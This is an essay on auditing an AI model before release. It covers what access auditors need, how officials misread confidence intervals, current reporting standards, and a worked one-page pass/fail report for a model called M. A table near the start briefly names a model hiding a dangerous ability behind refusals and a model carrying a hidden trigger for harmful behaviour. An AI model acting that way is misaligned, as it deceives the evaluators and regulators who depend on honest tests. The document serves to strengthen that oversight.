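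*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that testing a model from the outside (black-box testing) takes fewer resources than other audits, so an auditor can repeat it often, and that it reveals less about trade secrets. The same test works on models with different internal designs, so it is easier to apply one standard to every developer. The results also concern the particular model that the developer will release, which matters because the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently.

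Even so, the paper accepts that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and it supports further access when the question requires it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The access needed to evaluate M depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim about M | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It fails on fewer than 1% of requests in the defined population | Black-box test on a random sample |
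| It fails on fewer than 1% of requests in real use | Samples of real traffic, or reliable figures on its mix |
| The public service runs the tested version | Proof from secure hardware, or developer records that an auditor can check |
| It would still be safe if its filter failed | Separate access to the model and the filter |
| It lacks a dangerous ability and is not merely refusing | Further training by the auditor, as well as capability tests |
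| It has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour | Weights and training data, though current methods may still miss one |
| Its developer managed the risks responsibly | Internal documents, test records and interviews |

Developers can give auditors deeper access while limiting the risk to confidential information. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let auditors run many internal tests without copying the weights. They also describe secure rooms on the developer's premises and compare them with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Internal inspections cost more than sending prompts, so an authority might use the black-box gate for every version of M and inspect internally only for new models or claims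 about the most serious harms.

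## What should a regulator be able to read in the report?

The official who decides whether M goes on sale will usually see a report rather than the test data, and may have no statistical training. The report has to let that official act on the verdict and let a statistician check it.

### How people read intervals

The best-known evidence on how people read confidence intervals is a 2014 survey of Dutch students and researchers by Hoekstra and colleagues. It gave them six false statements about a professor's 95% confidence interval for an average, which ran from 0.1 to 0.4. Almost nobody rejected all six. People accepted three on average, according to *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*. One of the false statements was that we can be 95% confident that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which is how many textbooks explain a confidence interval.

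Surveys in other countries gave similar results. Lytsy and colleagues report that 50% to 80% of first-year students in Spain accepted each of the false statements, and that about 90% of 362 participants in China accepted at least one.

Psychologists disagree about what these answers mean. Miller and Ulrich suggested that people may have read the statements in an unusual but correct way, perhaps thinking of many repeated intervals. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data supports this, and that the correct readings only restate the definition of an interval and give no information about where the average lies. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the survey's design may have produced its result. They added two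 correct statements to the questionnaire, because a list of only false statements cannot show whether people accept false statements more readily than true ones.

None of these studies tested regulators or auditors. But even if the critics are right about the survey, M's report should give the verdict and explain the 5% risk in words, rather than expect an official to work out the verdict from an interval.

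In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on whether people trust a number less when told it is uncertain. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. Disclosing uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. The experiments used facts from the news, such as migration figures, so they are indirect evidence about safety reports. Still, they suggest that M's tester would lose little trust by printing "0.37%, and at most 0.89%", and might lose more by writing that the result is "subject to some uncertainty".

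### What the reporting guides require

No current guide covers a gate like M's from start to finish. The US government's main document on the subject, NIST AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026, mainly for technical staff, and took comments until the end of March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was still citing the draft in July. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote its own guide for outside evaluators. That guide leaves out refusal tests and the interpretation of results, both of which M's gate needs.

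The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers reports on tests of chemical and biological capability. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum version and a full version. Every detail has to appear in the developer's own report, so that readers don't have to look up a benchmark's original paper. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report what it saw.

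On sample size, STREAM requires a report to state the number of questions and, if the developer used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. The international network recommends a power analysis. NIST's draft treats the number of trials per question as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and the Princeton researchers run each task five times. Repeats add little to an estimate of M's failure rate, but they would show whether M fails on the same few requests every time, which its developer could fix, or on different ones. STREAM's checklist does not include an effective sample size, so a report could meet the standard and still count 50 paraphrases of one question as 50 questions.

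STREAM calls for reporting the number of runs and some measure of uncertainty. According to the Princeton comment, the NIST draft separates randomness in the model's answers from randomness in the choice of questions. The comment also recommends reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. This would be useful for M, because two models with 18 failures each could pose very different risks if one gave a complete recipe and the other only vague hints.

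When a judge grades the answers, STREAM requires the report to name the model behind it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared it with human graders. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample entry in which three experts grade 192 of 1,920 answers and their grades correlate with the judge's at about 0.8. That entry would not be enough for M, because the correlation doesn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed or how many acceptable ones it flagged, and the tester needs both figures to correct the result. The Princeton researchers found that errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark made agents that were right look overconfident. Removing the affected tasks improved almost every agent's score for predicting its own success.

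STREAM is strictest about the model version. The report must say whether the tested version was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how much the two differ in capability. STREAM also requires the developer to explain which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to decide whether a model is safe.

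Two other documents cover related topics: AEF-1 deals with evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest, and NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), deals with how to design an assessment. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, did raise the problem of lay readers in its response to AI 800-2, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). It points out that test results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge the non-technical people who use those results.

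### What developers report in practice

No one appears to have systematically counted how often system cards include confidence intervals. The closest evidence is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled intervals for it, while OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. But Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores, which the other two included.

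Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarised across the reports, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and 8 of these were met fully. No report even partly met the other seven, which included a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The comparison covers only three reports, all older than STREAM and among the most detailed of their time. Their impression is that reporting is improving.

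A report has to identify the exact test, because different versions can give different results. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer. On that version o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so a reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

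Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, studied reporting on a much larger scale, checking what information came with about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the wording of the prompt. The typical benchmark had only about 11% of the documentation in their scheme. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers could seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

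These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, most of them unrelated to safety. Reuel and colleagues' solution is still useful for M because they keep one record of each result and display it differently for researchers and policy readers. M's authority could likewise publish one page for officials and make the full record available to anyone who wants to check the calculation.

### A one-page format

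The page needs eleven fields. Leaving out any of them allows a particular mistake.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Claim | People quote a pass on one kind of harm as proof that the model is safe in general |
| Population | A reader assumes that the result covers real users, who may word their requests differently |
| Limit and who set it | Nobody can tell whether the score is good, or whether the developer chose the limit after seeing it |
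| Model version and dates | The developer uses the result to advertise a later model |
| Trials and effective sample size | Thousands of near-copies look like thousands of separate requests |
| Failures | A percentage hides whether it comes from one failure or a hundred, and how bad they were |
| Grader error | Harmful answers that the grader missed count as safe |
| Upper bound and method | The tester picks whichever formula gives a pass |
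| Verdict | Each reader applies a private pass mark |
| Exclusions | The tester drops awkward failures or leaves out earlier attempts |
| Expiry | The pass outlives the model or the way people use it |

The report should name the authority that set the limit, because the limit is a decision about how much harm to tolerate. If the report named the tester instead, an official might mistake a 1% limit for a scientific finding. The report should also give the test dates, because a developer can change a filter or a hidden instruction without changing the model's version number.

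### The report on model M

Suppose the tester wants to learn whether wording affects M's answers, and therefore sends each request in two wordings. To save labour, a judge reads the answers first. The test goes as follows:

1. The tester draws 3,000 requests at random from the population and sends M two wordings of each, which gives 6,000 answers.
2. The judge flags 138 answers. Three people read all of these, and a majority call 18 of them harmful.
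3. The same people read one randomly chosen answer to each of 1,500 of the requests. They find one harmful answer that the judge had not flagged.

The 18 confirmed failures are 0.30% of the 6,000 answers. One missed failure in 1,500 adds another 0.07%, so the estimated failure rate is 0.37%, or about 22 failures, of which the judge caught 18.

The tester then calculates the upper bound in two parts. For the failures that the judge flagged, the two wordings of each request form a cluster. The authority fixed the correlation within a cluster at 0.5 before the test, so the design effect is 1.5 and the 6,000 answers count as 4,000 independent trials. Dividing the 18 failures by 1.5 as well gives 12. The exact 97.5% upper bound for 12 failures in 4,000 trials is 0.52%.

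The 1,500 answers used to bound the failures that the judge missed all belong to different requests, so they need no adjustment for clustering. The exact 97.5% upper bound for 1 failure in 1,500 is 0.37%. The two bounds add up to 0.89%, and the risk that this total is too low is at most about 5%. The adjustment for clustering in the other bound is approximate, but the total would be 0.94% even if M always treated both wordings of a request alike, so the verdict does not depend on the assumed correlation.

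| Field | Entry for M |
|---|---|
| Claim | M gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests in the defined population |
| Population | The authority's written population of requests for dangerous help; 3,000 requests drawn at random, each in two wordings drawn in the authority's proportions |
| Limit and who set it | 1%, set by the authority before the test, on the basis that it tolerates 1,000 harmful answers a year |
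| Model version and dates | M 2.1, with the filters and temperature that users get; tested 7–18 September 2026 |
| Trials and effective sample size | 6,000 answers, worth 4,000 independent trials |
| Failures | 18 confirmed, 2 of them with complete instructions; 1 more in a check of 1,500 answers; estimated rate 0.37% |
| Grader error | The judge wrongly flagged 2.0% of acceptable answers and caught an estimated 82% of harmful ones; people checked for both errors and disagreed among themselves on 26 answers |
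| Upper bound and method | 0.89% at 95% confidence; sum of two exact one-sided bounds, adjusted for clustering |
| Verdict | Pass; a second missed failure would have made it inconclusive |
| Exclusions | None; 9 technical faults, all resent once and answered; first attempt by any version of M |
| Expiry | 18 September 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, filters, hidden instructions, default temperature or tools, or if monitoring raises an alarm |

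Several of these entries affect how a careful reader interprets the result. The estimate that the judge caught 82% of failures is based on a single missed failure, and the data are also compatible with a judge that catches fewer than half. The upper bound accounts for this uncertainty. Ignoring both clustering and missed failures would have given an upper bound of 0.44%, half the correct figure. Using the judge's flags without any human check would have put the failure rate at 2.3%, more than twice the limit.

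The verdict entry shows how close the result was. With two missed failures in the sample of 1,500, the total bound would have been just over 1%. Reed and colleagues could not find this kind of information in any of the three developers' reports.

Below the table, the page would give the verdict in plain words:

> M 2.1 passes the 1% gate for dangerous requests. We estimate it gives harmful help on about 4 of every 1,000 such requests. After allowing for chance and grading mistakes, our upper estimate is 9 in 1,000, below the limit of 10. A model that did not meet the limit would pass this test at most about 1 time in 20. The pass covers only this version and requests like those in the test, and it expires no later than 18 September 2027.

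The sentence about 1 time in 20 describes the test, not the probability that M itself is below the limit. Calculating that probability would require a prior.

Officials may find yearly totals easier to use. M would give about 370 harmful answers a year, or 890 at the upper bound, and the authority tolerates 1,000. The 370 and 890 are based on the traffic estimate behind the 1% limit, so any error in that estimate would affect them too.

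### Misleading summaries

M's developer might announce that the model is "99.6% safe", which is correctly calculated as 100% minus 0.37%, rounded. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that M has a 99.6% chance of being safe, or that 99.6% of all conversations are safe, although the test used only dangerous requests. The wording also makes bad models sound good. A model that failed on 6% of dangerous requests, six times the limit, would be "94% safe". Nor does the figure show the size of the test. One failure in 250 independent requests also gives 99.6%, but the upper bound is then 1.9%, which is above the 1% limit, so the model does not pass.

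"No significant risk found" is worse because it can be true of a model that breaks the limit. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests and the model fails on 3. A model exactly at the 1% limit would fail at least that often about 8% of the time, so the excess is not statistically significant at the 5% level. But the observed rate is three times the limit, and the upper bound is 7.6%. Most officials will also take "significant" to mean large or important, while the tester means only that the sample was too small to prove an excess.

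Readers can't check a green tick shown without the number of answers tested. It could stand for M's 6,000 answers or for ten answers with no failures, which would leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If two products both carry the tick, a buyer will assume they did about equally well. A tick can work as a link to the full page if it shows the model version and disappears when the pass expires.

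### Does a pass invite false assurance?

Some critics would object to the word "pass" even at the top of a complete report, because people will remember the word and forget the conditions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how this can happen with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's ability to persuade people as "Medium", although by its preregistered thresholds the model's voice conversations were low risk and its written text only "marginally" crossed into medium. The label comes first in that part of the card, and Samadi argues that readers may repeat it without the qualification. M's pass has the same weakness, since its upper bound of 0.89% is not far below the limit.

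Alternatively, a developer can publish the evidence and base its conclusion on an overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer this while the science is young, but recommend that they at least publish in advance which results would raise their concern. An overall judgement can account for things that a single test misses, but an outsider cannot recalculate it, and a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in the outcome.

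The stronger reply to the critics is that an official must decide whether M goes on sale even if the report contains no verdict. Without one, the official will apply an unwritten pass mark. Two officials could then treat the same result differently, and the developer could not know beforehand what it had to achieve. An inconclusive verdict spares the tester from calling a borderline model good or bad, but someone must still decide what happens to the model in the meantime.

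This reply justifies having a verdict, but not letting a developer print just "passed" on an advertisement. The authority can regulate advertising separately, by allowing developers to mention the result only with the claim, the model version and the expiry date. "M 2.1 passed the 1% gate for dangerous requests, valid until September 2027" is short enough for an advertisement, and a reader can at least ask what the 1% refers to.
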